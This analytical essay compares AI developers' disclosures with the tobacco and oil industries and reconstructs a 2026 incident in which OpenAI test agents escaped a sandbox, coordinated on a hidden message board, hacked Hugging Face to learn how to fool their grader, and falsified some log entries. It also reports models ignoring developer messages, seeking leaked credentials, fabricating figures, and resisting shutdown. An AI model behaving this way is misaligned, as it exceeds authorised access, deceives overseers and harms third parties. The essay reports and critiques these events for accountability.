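These cases resemble the tobacco story in some ways. The companies know more than the public, they earn money from the products, and some of their staff objected before outsiders did. Lawsuits have also begun to reveal messages the companies would have preferred to keep private.

The most obvious difference from the tobacco companies is that AI developers publish a lot of unwelcome information about their own products. OpenAI wrote about its testers' doubts and models that might advise criminals, and Anthropic published figures that cast doubt on its own tests of Mythos 5.2. In the history that Bommasani and colleagues describe, tobacco companies shared their evidence only when litigation forced them to. It would be unfair to equate a company that reports a fault within a week with one that spent decades denying that its products caused cancer.

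This difference does not clear the developers, because a company can be open about some risks and secretive about others. Publishing one embarrassing result may even lead readers to wrongly assume that it has no worse ones. The only way to find out is to compare what a company published with everything it had. Outsiders have been able to do this for tobacco companies, but not yet for any AI developer.

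The science is also less settled for AI than it was for tobacco. By the 1950s researchers had measured how much more often smokers died, and tobacco companies tried to make a fairly clear result look doubtful. Many of the most serious claims about AI are forecasts, and informed people inside the companies disagree about them, so a developer that says it is uncertain may be honest. Neither Meta's rulebook nor OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update shows a company trying to discredit outside research as the tobacco industry did.

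The oil industry is probably a better comparison for these forecasts. Bommasani and colleagues describe energy companies' internal documents, which included simulations that predicted several kinds of future harm. The predicted consequences were speculative but potentially irreversible, and governments would have benefited from seeing them. An AI developer with an internal estimate of the chance of disaster is in a similar position. The tobacco comparison fits better for harms that have already happened, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to die, because a company can count the complaints and compare them with its advertising.

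Conclusions are also limited for now because internal evidence can take years to emerge. The tobacco settlement came 44 years after the misleading statements of 1954. Meta's messages took about two years to become public, and most of the state lawsuits against OpenAI are only months old. Discovery in those cases could produce the dated internal warnings that Florida's complaint lacks, or show that OpenAI's staff were as surprised as everyone else.

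The lawsuits could also make future evidence scarcer. Florida has used OpenAI's published report on GPT-4 as proof that the company knew about a danger, and New Mexico has used the emails of Meta employees who tried to prevent one. A cautious lawyer might conclude that staff should write fewer reports and emails. Ezell and Bucknall's policy options include both limits on confidentiality and wider legal privileges, which let a company keep certain documents out of court. Privileges might encourage a developer to investigate a suspected fault honestly and record what it finds, but they could also keep that record from the people the fault has harmed.

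## One incident as told by the company and by outside investigators

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts the model cards that Rao and colleagues studied. Over the next two months, Hugging Face, OpenAI and a small team of outside investigators each published an account of the incident. These accounts changed considerably during that time. OpenAI let the investigators see some of its raw records, so readers can compare what the company said with at least part of the evidence it had.

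### How the public account changed

| Date | Who gave the account | Scale | Cause | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Tens of thousands of automated actions | AI agents running on an unknown model | One weekend |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Two models, number of agents not given | Models looking for the answers to a test | Not given |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff at a conference | Agents working together through a message board | Behaviour that had already appeared in training | Since May |
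| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators | About 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of them in the attack | Training that had rewarded cheating, and attempts to fool the test's scorer | Since 20 April |
| 16 September | OpenAI | Six further incidents | Various, including hiding mistakes and seeking login credentials | Since October 2025 |

Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible when it disclosed the break-in on 16 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI later said it had not known either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later its staff found evidence that the attackers were OpenAI's own agents, and the company said so publicly the next day.

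OpenAI (2026) filed that acknowledgement under "Security" and called its findings preliminary. It said GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" had been "hyperfocused" on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and had gone to Hugging Face for the answers. OpenAI did not say how many agents had taken part or when they had first misbehaved, so a reader could reasonably have pictured one or two models cheating on one test.

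A week later, on 28 July, OpenAI clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Some people had taken "pre-release" to mean the company's next flagship, and Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the model GPT-6. OpenAI also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack.

The next day Hugging Face published its own technical account. Fortune (2026) was wrong about at least some of the agents when it summarised the lesson under the heading "The AI didn’t know it was hacking, it was just completing a task", and suggested that the models may not have thought of what they did as cheating. In August OpenAI published a passage in which one agent reasoned, "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope", and then called this "arguably unauthorized".

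The largest correction to the reported cause and duration came on 5 August, when two OpenAI researchers spoke at Black Hat, a security conference. They disclosed that agents had been communicating through an improvised message board, and that the trouble had started in May. Gravestein (2026) pointed out that the agents had begun to hack OpenAI's internal systems during training, whereas the public had until then connected the hacking with a test. The break-in at Hugging Face did happen during a test. The software developer Willison (2026) suspected that the hacking having begun in training was the key to what had gone wrong, because a model in training is learning which behaviour earns a reward.

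The first figures were published on 26 August. The outside investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and found that they had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. OpenAI reported that its agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. It also moved the incident's start date earlier again, to 20 April, when an agent first left a file where it should not have.

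### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, with a more readable companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The outside investigators, from the model-testing organisation METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The page counts below are from a Fortune article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

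| | OpenAI's technical report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Period covered | 20 April to 29 July | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the data from 7 July onwards |
| The models' own words | Hardly any | Up to thirty passages of raw reasoning, plus paraphrases and many messages |
| Missed warnings | Late May, 27 June and 5 July | Outside the agreed scope |
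| Left out | The prompt, and why early warnings did not reach the people in charge | How the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a pattern, and how well OpenAI responded |

The shorter report contains the more damaging admissions. In it, OpenAI wrote that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents using the board during an ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the first agent got into Hugging Face's servers.

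OpenAI described these failures in two ways on the same day. In its technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which means only that an earlier response was possible. In the companion post, it conceded fault by writing that the signals "should have triggered" one. One would usually expect the blunter wording in the technical document. Legal advice may explain the reversal, since OpenAI had outside counsel working on the investigation and fifteen state attorneys general had already told it to preserve evidence. In the press, both Forlini and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quoted the milder "could".

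Forlini also noticed that the technical report contained none of the models' "chilling" messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at Black Hat. The criticism is fair, but the companion post has about fifteen passages of the agents' reasoning, including some from agents that refused to take part. One of these wrote that others were breaking into Hugging Face, which it called "clearly unethical", and added, "We won't." Anyone who read only the technical report, the longer and more official of OpenAI's two documents, would have missed the evidence that some agents recognised what they were doing.

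The accounts also disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report said the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", much as the company had said in July. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of meeting on the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the answer improperly, so they went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer by finding out how it worked.

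The agents were mistaken about this, because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. In the companion post, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score." OpenAI gives both explanations in that post. It calls looking up solutions a "primary driver" of the incident, and several paragraphs later explains that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right answer. The difference matters for judging the risk, because looking up answers is a familiar kind of cheating, whereas these agents were trying to deceive whoever or whatever marked their work.

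The two reports are hard to reconcile on whether agents altered the records used to check their work. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues estimated that about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them contained entries that agents had falsified. These entries were small, obvious tests of the technique, and the investigators found no sign that agents had used it to hide anything important. But they regarded their transcripts as the record a scorer would have used. The two statements could both be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record, but then OpenAI should have explained the difference. Someone who read only its report would conclude that the agents had failed to alter the evidence.

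### The terms of the outside inquiry

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, carried out the inquiry. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the dates the outside investigators could examine and agreed with them on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR and Redwood had already proposed for inquiries of this kind, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a sensible question, and the answer was yes, because many of the tasks were impossible. It was also the question whose answer was most likely to make the models look less alarming.

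OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the finished report, except for a general description of these terms. As a safeguard, the investigators state at the top that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they mark in the text. The marked removals include details of how OpenAI trained and used the main model. OpenAI cited intellectual property in limiting the report to thirty passages of raw reasoning, although the investigators' private report to the company had included more than 100. They paraphrased the rest in curly brackets, so readers can at least tell which words are the model's. OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

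OpenAI arguably controlled the inquiry. It chose a review period that began a month after the first missed warning and ended before the agents' worst intrusion into the company's own systems. It ruled out questions about its safeguards, its investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and they had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not search its systems.

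Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about a subtler pressure, METR's need for good relations with developers. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from allowing outside investigations. They write that this pressure "impacted judgment calls" about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

They nevertheless called the exercise "an excellent precedent", and the best support for that view is how they got their data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check for gaps, the investigators took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. The sample included 15 messages about attacking Hugging Face, and they found the author of only three. They reported the problem, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much larger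 set. They estimate that this set contains slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the week of the attack. The rest is missing because many of the transcripts have small gaps. A company determined to keep the investigators ignorant would probably have ended their access after the first two days and published the first draft.

Another weakness of the inquiry had little to do with OpenAI's terms. The investigators could not read that many transcripts in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, read most of them. They caught it giving a misleadingly mild account of one agent's deception, and they say they cannot rule out that it lied elsewhere.

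The inquiry therefore deserves a good deal of trust on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but the public has only OpenAI's own account of what the company knew and when.

### From security breach to misalignment

OpenAI's acknowledgement of 21 July does not contain the word "misalignment". OpenAI wrote that it needed to strengthen its model's alignment, but the main lesson it drew was that "model security and safety" had to keep up with capabilities. In August, Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted. By 26 August, OpenAI was calling the incident a "warning shot" and listing four patterns of misalignment behind it, from cheating to adopting goals from other agents. CyberScoop interpreted OpenAI as concluding that alignment had failed as much as security had.

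OpenAI explained the change in the companion post by saying that in early July it did not yet understand what the message board and the unauthorised internet access meant for alignment. In the technical report, it added that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that it would add misalignment to its incident response plan. This explanation is plausible, because the alerts had come from security tools and gone to security staff, who found a compromised service, repaired it and moved on.

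Some critics thought "misalignment" was the less candid word, even though it is the more frightening one. The National (2026) quoted a widely shared LinkedIn post whose author complained that people were discussing "rogue" models and "not what OpenAI just did". Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that he found the same framing "very interesting" and that the two companies seemed to be blaming the model. Newport went further and denied that there was any rogue agent. He thought that systems built for ExploitGym are supposed to get around restrictions and hack into servers, and that the real problem was "OpenAI’s sloppiness".

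The August reports support Newport's point about sloppiness but count against the rest of his argument. The instructions limited each agent to one specified weakness in its target, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents discussed this limit at length and worked very hard to get around it. The agents also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. This behaviour fits the usual definition of misalignment.

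But calling it misalignment doesn't excuse OpenAI, which trained the models. Its researchers found that cheating had increased during the training runs that led to the main model, and that training had rewarded some of it. OpenAI had also given the agents a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI has systems that monitor its models' reasoning, but it was not running them on the test. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

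The technical report nonetheless calls the incident "an outlier scenario" caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Several OpenAI researchers had told Wijk and colleagues that the models had shown a general tendency to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The investigators could mention this only in a footnote, because the inquiry's scope excluded, among other questions, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

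### Early uncertainty or softening

Some of the July account was wrong because nobody yet knew better. Hugging Face had its own evidence and also believed that the agents were seeking answers. Wijk and colleagues revised their report substantially after each return visit, and for a while they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project, when it was an agent's name. OpenAI had to reconstruct the agents' motives from a huge volume of text that it had not been monitoring. It would be unfair to say that OpenAI softened its first explanation of the motive.

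OpenAI also made its corrections publicly, adding dated updates at the top of its original post and leaving the phrase "pre-release model" in the text below. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes don't mean the reporting failed, and that it would have failed if the claims had been changed silently. That seems right, but a company can correct every statement it has made and still leave other facts undisclosed.

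The message board is the clearest example. According to OpenAI's report, staff had identified it by 27 June, and in the first hours of 20 July they shut down 311 storage areas that agents had been using for messages. OpenAI did not mention that agents had been communicating in its acknowledgement on 21 July or in the several updates it added on 28 July. The public found out on 5 August. OpenAI also left out of the acknowledgement that agents had seized control of an internal service two weeks earlier, and instead told readers that its tests run in "a highly isolated environment".

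There are innocent explanations for part of this. OpenAI wrote the first post within about a day of connecting its agents to the attack, and it deserves credit for not waiting. The August report may also describe with hindsight what staff in July saw only as some odd files. And OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the board. These explanations account much less well for the company's silence about the messages a week later. OpenAI could have said that agents had been sending each other messages, and that it had seen signs of this before, without helping an attacker or waiting for the investigation to finish.

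OpenAI seems to have been wrong about motive and scale because it was uncertain, but it seems to have withheld information about earlier warnings. It later disclosed that information, and nearly all the evidence of the withholding comes from OpenAI itself, which published the dates that make the comparison possible.

### The wiki and the new reporting process

A second incident is harder to defend, because outsiders revealed it. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents were OpenAI's, and Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reported that company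 officials had known about the posts for weeks and kept quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face.

OpenAI acknowledged the incident on X the next day, writing that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents (quoted by Gizmodo). It also said that neither it nor the industry had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* qualified that claim by noting that OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm. But those reports go to regulators, and a neglected wiki full of odd messages does not clearly fit either category.

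OpenAI published its new process on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six more incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes them. In one, an unreleased model in the Astra family had written notes to itself that included directions to ignore the developer's messages, and OpenAI found 27 such notes. In another, a model looked for other people's leaked login keys and made up company earnings figures when it could not get the real data. One of the six was not really new, since it concerned agents treating the same internal service as a message board during training. OpenAI said it had observed all six in the past six months, but the earliest dated from October, so the company presumably took months to notice that one.

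Under the process, any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment staff then decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI promises to publish cases that are ready within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, follow a slower track with no fixed deadline, although OpenAI may issue an early notice. An employee who disagrees with a decision to keep a case private can appeal to senior leadership.

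This is better than having no process, and Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company hopes it will inform shared standards and regulation. But the deadlines are firmest for the simplest cases, and another break-in like the one at Hugging Face would almost certainly go on the slow track. OpenAI also makes the final decision itself. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States would not have covered these events, and that "voluntary disclosure has its limits". If California is right that OpenAI reported losing control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing, the public has heard about only a small share of those cases, though many may have been trivial.

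The process could have made a difference in the spring. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the message board. If someone had flagged this and the reviewers had judged it ready to publish, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 3 June, more than five weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. But the team might not have recognised that it was worth reporting. A month later, the staff on call looked at the same message board and let the test continue.

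## What Anthropic's employees said and what its prospectus said

In September 2026, two Anthropic researchers told the public that AI might kill everyone. Less than seven weeks later, the company described the same danger to investors in its prospectus. Both accounts came from one company and concerned the same technology, so the differences are probably due to the speaker, the audience, and the consequences of a mistake.

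### A resignation and a reply

Jacob Coxon worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of text. He resigned in early September in a series of posts on X. The Turkish news site Harici reproduced the first, in which he wrote that neither company "is acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, and a self-improving system would build its own successors. He added that the people developing AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes his prediction of "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire "real power and resources".

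The State of AI reports that Coxon had joined Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, and that he thought the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, in a post quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reported this a little more mildly, as the lack of a clear plan. The difference is substantive, because a company can have several promising lines of research and still not know whether any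 would work on a system smarter than its makers.

Anthropic's official reply was much calmer. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open that AI would bring "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". It also pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to its safety framework, which sets out when to slow development. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic was one of the developers that had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

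The reply doesn't contradict Hubinger, but "unprecedented risks" could describe a wave of bank hacks as easily as the end of humanity. A reader who saw only the reply would not have guessed that the head of alignment science put the chance of extinction at one in ten or higher. This softening fits the public-relations charge, unless the people who approved the reply honestly thought Hubinger was wrong. They may also have been cautious because US law restricts what a company can say in public while it prepares to sell shares.

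### What employees are free to say

In 2024 a researcher who left OpenAI and talked like Coxon would have risked a lot of money. That May, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and not to reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause, and OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce it. In July Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had barred people from disparaging the company, and said it would not enforce this against anyone who wanted to raise a safety concern.

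In June, between those two admissions, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws protect people who report crimes and many of the dangers of AI break no law. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to promise not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

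The law has met part of this request. Since January 2026, California's SB-53 has barred developers of the most advanced models from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to their own managers. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law would probably not have protected Coxon, because he worked on pretraining and it covers employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. He also complained on X, which is not a channel the law lists. Employees who criticise their company in public still depend mainly on its policies for protection. In its survey of developers, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Anthropic for its public whistleblowing policy, which sets out what concerns staff can report and who can report them.

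The customs around employees speaking out have changed more than the law has. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety since 2023. An employee takes much less risk in agreeing with such letters when the employer's founders are signing them.

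Coxon did give up money by leaving two months before any of his shares would have vested and become his to keep. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But anyone who left then would have lost the same shares, whatever they said. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI threatened to take back shares from people who would not promise to keep quiet.

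### How risk factors work

A company is liable for an important falsehood or omission in its prospectus even if nobody meant to mislead. Its directors, the officers who sign and the banks that underwrite the sale are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. Investors can recover at most the offering price of their shares. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in an offering that closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026), so the theoretical limit on what they could recover is about $93.5 billion.

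These rules encourage lawyers to add warnings, because investors who were told about a danger cannot easily complain later that they weren't. Adding a page has almost no downside, although a company whose risk factors run past 15 pages must also provide a summary of no more than two pages near the front. Risk factor sections therefore tend to grow, and a warning is weak evidence that the company is worried.

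The same lawyers also have reasons to make each warning as mild as they safely can. The company is trying to sell shares, and people who are not investors may use a blunt admission in their own lawsuits, as Florida did with OpenAI's published report on GPT-4. A vague sentence is also much harder to prove false. Almost nothing that happens could disprove "AI could cause serious harm", but a company that wrote "we put the chance of extinction at 12%" would have to defend the number. In the *Omnicare* case of 2015, the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in such a filing can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion.

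However, a company can get into trouble for describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Facebook's investors sued over its warning that outsiders might misuse people's data. They alleged that when Facebook wrote the warning, it knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. In 2023 an appeals court let that claim proceed. This is probably why Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", rather than only that they might be.

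The State of AI argues that existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss for five years because warnings about AI were part of its brand, but that a prospectus is different because the company makes its claims under threat of a lawsuit. This seems right for most of the risk factors, but not for extinction. Shareholders who can sue over a data leak or a collapse in sales could not sue after human extinction, so the threat of litigation gives lawyers little reason to describe that danger accurately. They need only worry about lesser disasters and how the warning looks in the meantime.

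Coxon and Hubinger had made the problem public. On 10 September, in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), business journalists wondered how Anthropic's law firm would handle "a doozy of a risk factor" and tried writing one themselves. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported on 29 September that the company planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic kept those words in the public version it filed four weeks later.

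### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October. On the cover, the company describes its share classes and its unusual system of control, and directs readers to the risk factors, which begin on page 26. It also states, as every prospectus must, that no regulator has approved the shares or vouched for the document's accuracy.

The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus run to 69,800 words, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), and would take nearly five hours to read at an ordinary speed. Facebook's ran to 15,600 words when it went public, and Ortutay found that SpaceX's filled 38 pages, compared with 93 for Anthropic's. Length probably reflects lawyers' habits at least as much as danger, though these comparisons impressed many journalists. The second-longest section in Mills's chart, at 50,400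 words, belongs to Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, and hardly anyone expects those to threaten human survival.

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's sentence on existential risk in full. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", and says regulators, policymakers and others in the industry have raised them too. The concern is that "sufficiently advanced AI systems" could pose existential risks if people develop and run them without appropriate safeguards, particularly if someone misuses them or lets them act with "a high degree of autonomy". The word "existential" is the fortieth of the sentence's 61 words.

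Anthropic wrote more directly about its existing models. It told investors that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could give meaningful help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that one of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more login details, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that these models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

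Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. The company says its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It adds that the models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, "including our safety research". If they misbehaved while doing this work, they could introduce faults into the next generation of models. Anthropic also acknowledges that AI models, including its own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down.

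The passage on insurance is the most original of the set. Anthropic wrote that there may be "no single insurer" with enough capacity to cover the harm a catastrophic AI incident could cause, and that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might not have enough either. Zeballos-Roig (2026) adds in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that the company's current policies may also fall short.

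Anthropic began its prospectus with the benefits of AI, writing in the introduction that it could "bring cures for major diseases within reach". Judging by the order of the headings in Mowshowitz's long commentary, existential risk comes up briefly near the front and again well into the risk factors, after the passages on computing power, staff, money, customers and competitors. But reporters were unlikely to miss the warning, because Coxon and Hubinger had given them a reason to look for it. Mills published her article on the day of the filing.

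### The two accounts side by side

The table uses the employees' posts and the press quotations from the prospectus.

| Subject | Anthropic's employees, September | Anthropic's prospectus, October |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | More than 10% likely within a decade (Hubinger) | Advanced AI could, without proper safeguards, pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Who is worried | "We really do earnestly believe" it (Hubinger) | People "within our organization", other researchers, regulators, policymakers and others in the industry |
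| Keeping control | No plan for superintelligence (Hubinger) | Safeguards "are incomplete", and models may advance faster than safety measures |
| AI that improves itself | Companies are "racing straight to" it (Coxon) | Models do a growing share of the company's research |
| Competition | Neither company "is acting responsibly" (Coxon) | Success depends on having the best models, which could conflict with safety practices |

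The accounts differ most on extinction and least on self-improvement. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that AI that speeds up its own development is Anthropic's "core business plan", and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, Coxon and the prospectus agree that Anthropic is working towards such AI, though Coxon calls this a gamble with people's lives and the prospectus presents it to investors as a strategy.

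On control, the prospectus is vaguer but not obviously more comforting. Investors learned from it that the safeguards were incomplete. Having no plan is a different problem, because a company without one does not know what safeguards to build. The passages that the press quoted, at least, did not disclose that the person in charge of the research did not yet know how to build safeguards for superintelligence.

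### Downplayed or extraordinary?

Mills called the risk factors "the wildest" in the history of share offerings, and also "unusually candid". Nolan used almost the same adjective. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing the danger down. He complained that it mentions existential risk only in the passive voice and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. He thinks it wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

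These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. The journalists compared Anthropic with other companies that sell shares, and by that standard they are clearly right. None of the 50 annual reports that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read closely mentioned dangerous AI capabilities. Mowshowitz compared the prospectus with what he thinks the people who run Anthropic believe, which is the relevant comparison for judging whether the company softened its warnings.

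Journalists also added some of the drama. Beneath its headline, ABC News wrote that Anthropic "says its products could pose" an existential risk. Anthropic had made a weaker statement about the technology in general, saying that people had raised concerns about sufficiently advanced AI systems, under certain conditions. ABC News printed the original sentence further down, so readers could compare the two.

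Mowshowitz's complaint about grammar is fair, because "concerns have been raised" leaves open whether Anthropic shares them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan notes. A company's chief executive must sign its registration statement. Amodei therefore put his name to a document that attributes the concerns to unnamed people "within our organization", though his own estimate is at least as gloomy as Hubinger's.

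His argument is weaker on misalignment. The statements on weapons, on models that conceal their aims and on break-ins during tests are specific, and most have "our models" as their subject. It is alarming for an investor to learn that Anthropic may become less able to measure its models' alignment while those models carry out its safety research. Calling that prosaic seems unfair, though the company does describe the consequences in the usual language of reputational harm and adverse effects on its business.

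The prospectus therefore describes past events frankly but is evasive about what Anthropic's leaders expect. The law on risk factors encourages this, because it punishes companies for leaving out known events and makes forecasts risky to state. Anthropic's lawyers may not have meant to hide anything, but an investor who wanted to know how likely the company's leaders think a catastrophe is would have learned more from the newspapers.

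### Harm to investors and harm to the public

Another complaint is that the prospectus addresses the wrong people. According to ABC News, the 90 or so pages cover events that could hurt Anthropic's reputation, business or finances. A disaster that kills thousands of people is included because it might lead to lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers.

Risk factors are meant to inform investors, so it would be strange to criticise a prospectus for being written for them. Anthropic also disclosed more than it had to. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) notes that the filing describes potential harm to the public as well as to customers. Nolan quotes its warning that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries" in ways that harm society. Saeri and colleagues checked 13 large listed developers of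 general-purpose AI and found that none had acknowledged that danger.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires its directors to weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. Anthropic gives that purpose on the cover of the filing as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". An event that harmed humanity would be a failure under the company's charter even if it cost the company nothing, so it would be reasonable to expect Anthropic to describe such harm in its own right, and not only as a financial risk.

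Investors can learn from the insurance passage that a catastrophe might cost Anthropic more than its insurers would pay. It follows that if one of Anthropic's models caused a disaster, there might not be enough money to compensate the victims. This matters to someone living near a hospital that depends on Claude, but they have little reason to open a share prospectus, and if they did, they would have to work out the implication themselves.

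### One scientist's estimate and a company's finding

Hubinger's 10% also differs from the prospectus because it is a personal estimate. He can reach it however he likes, and hold or revise it without persuading any colleagues. A company finding is a conclusion that the organisation has adopted through an agreed process, and for which it gives reasons that others can challenge.

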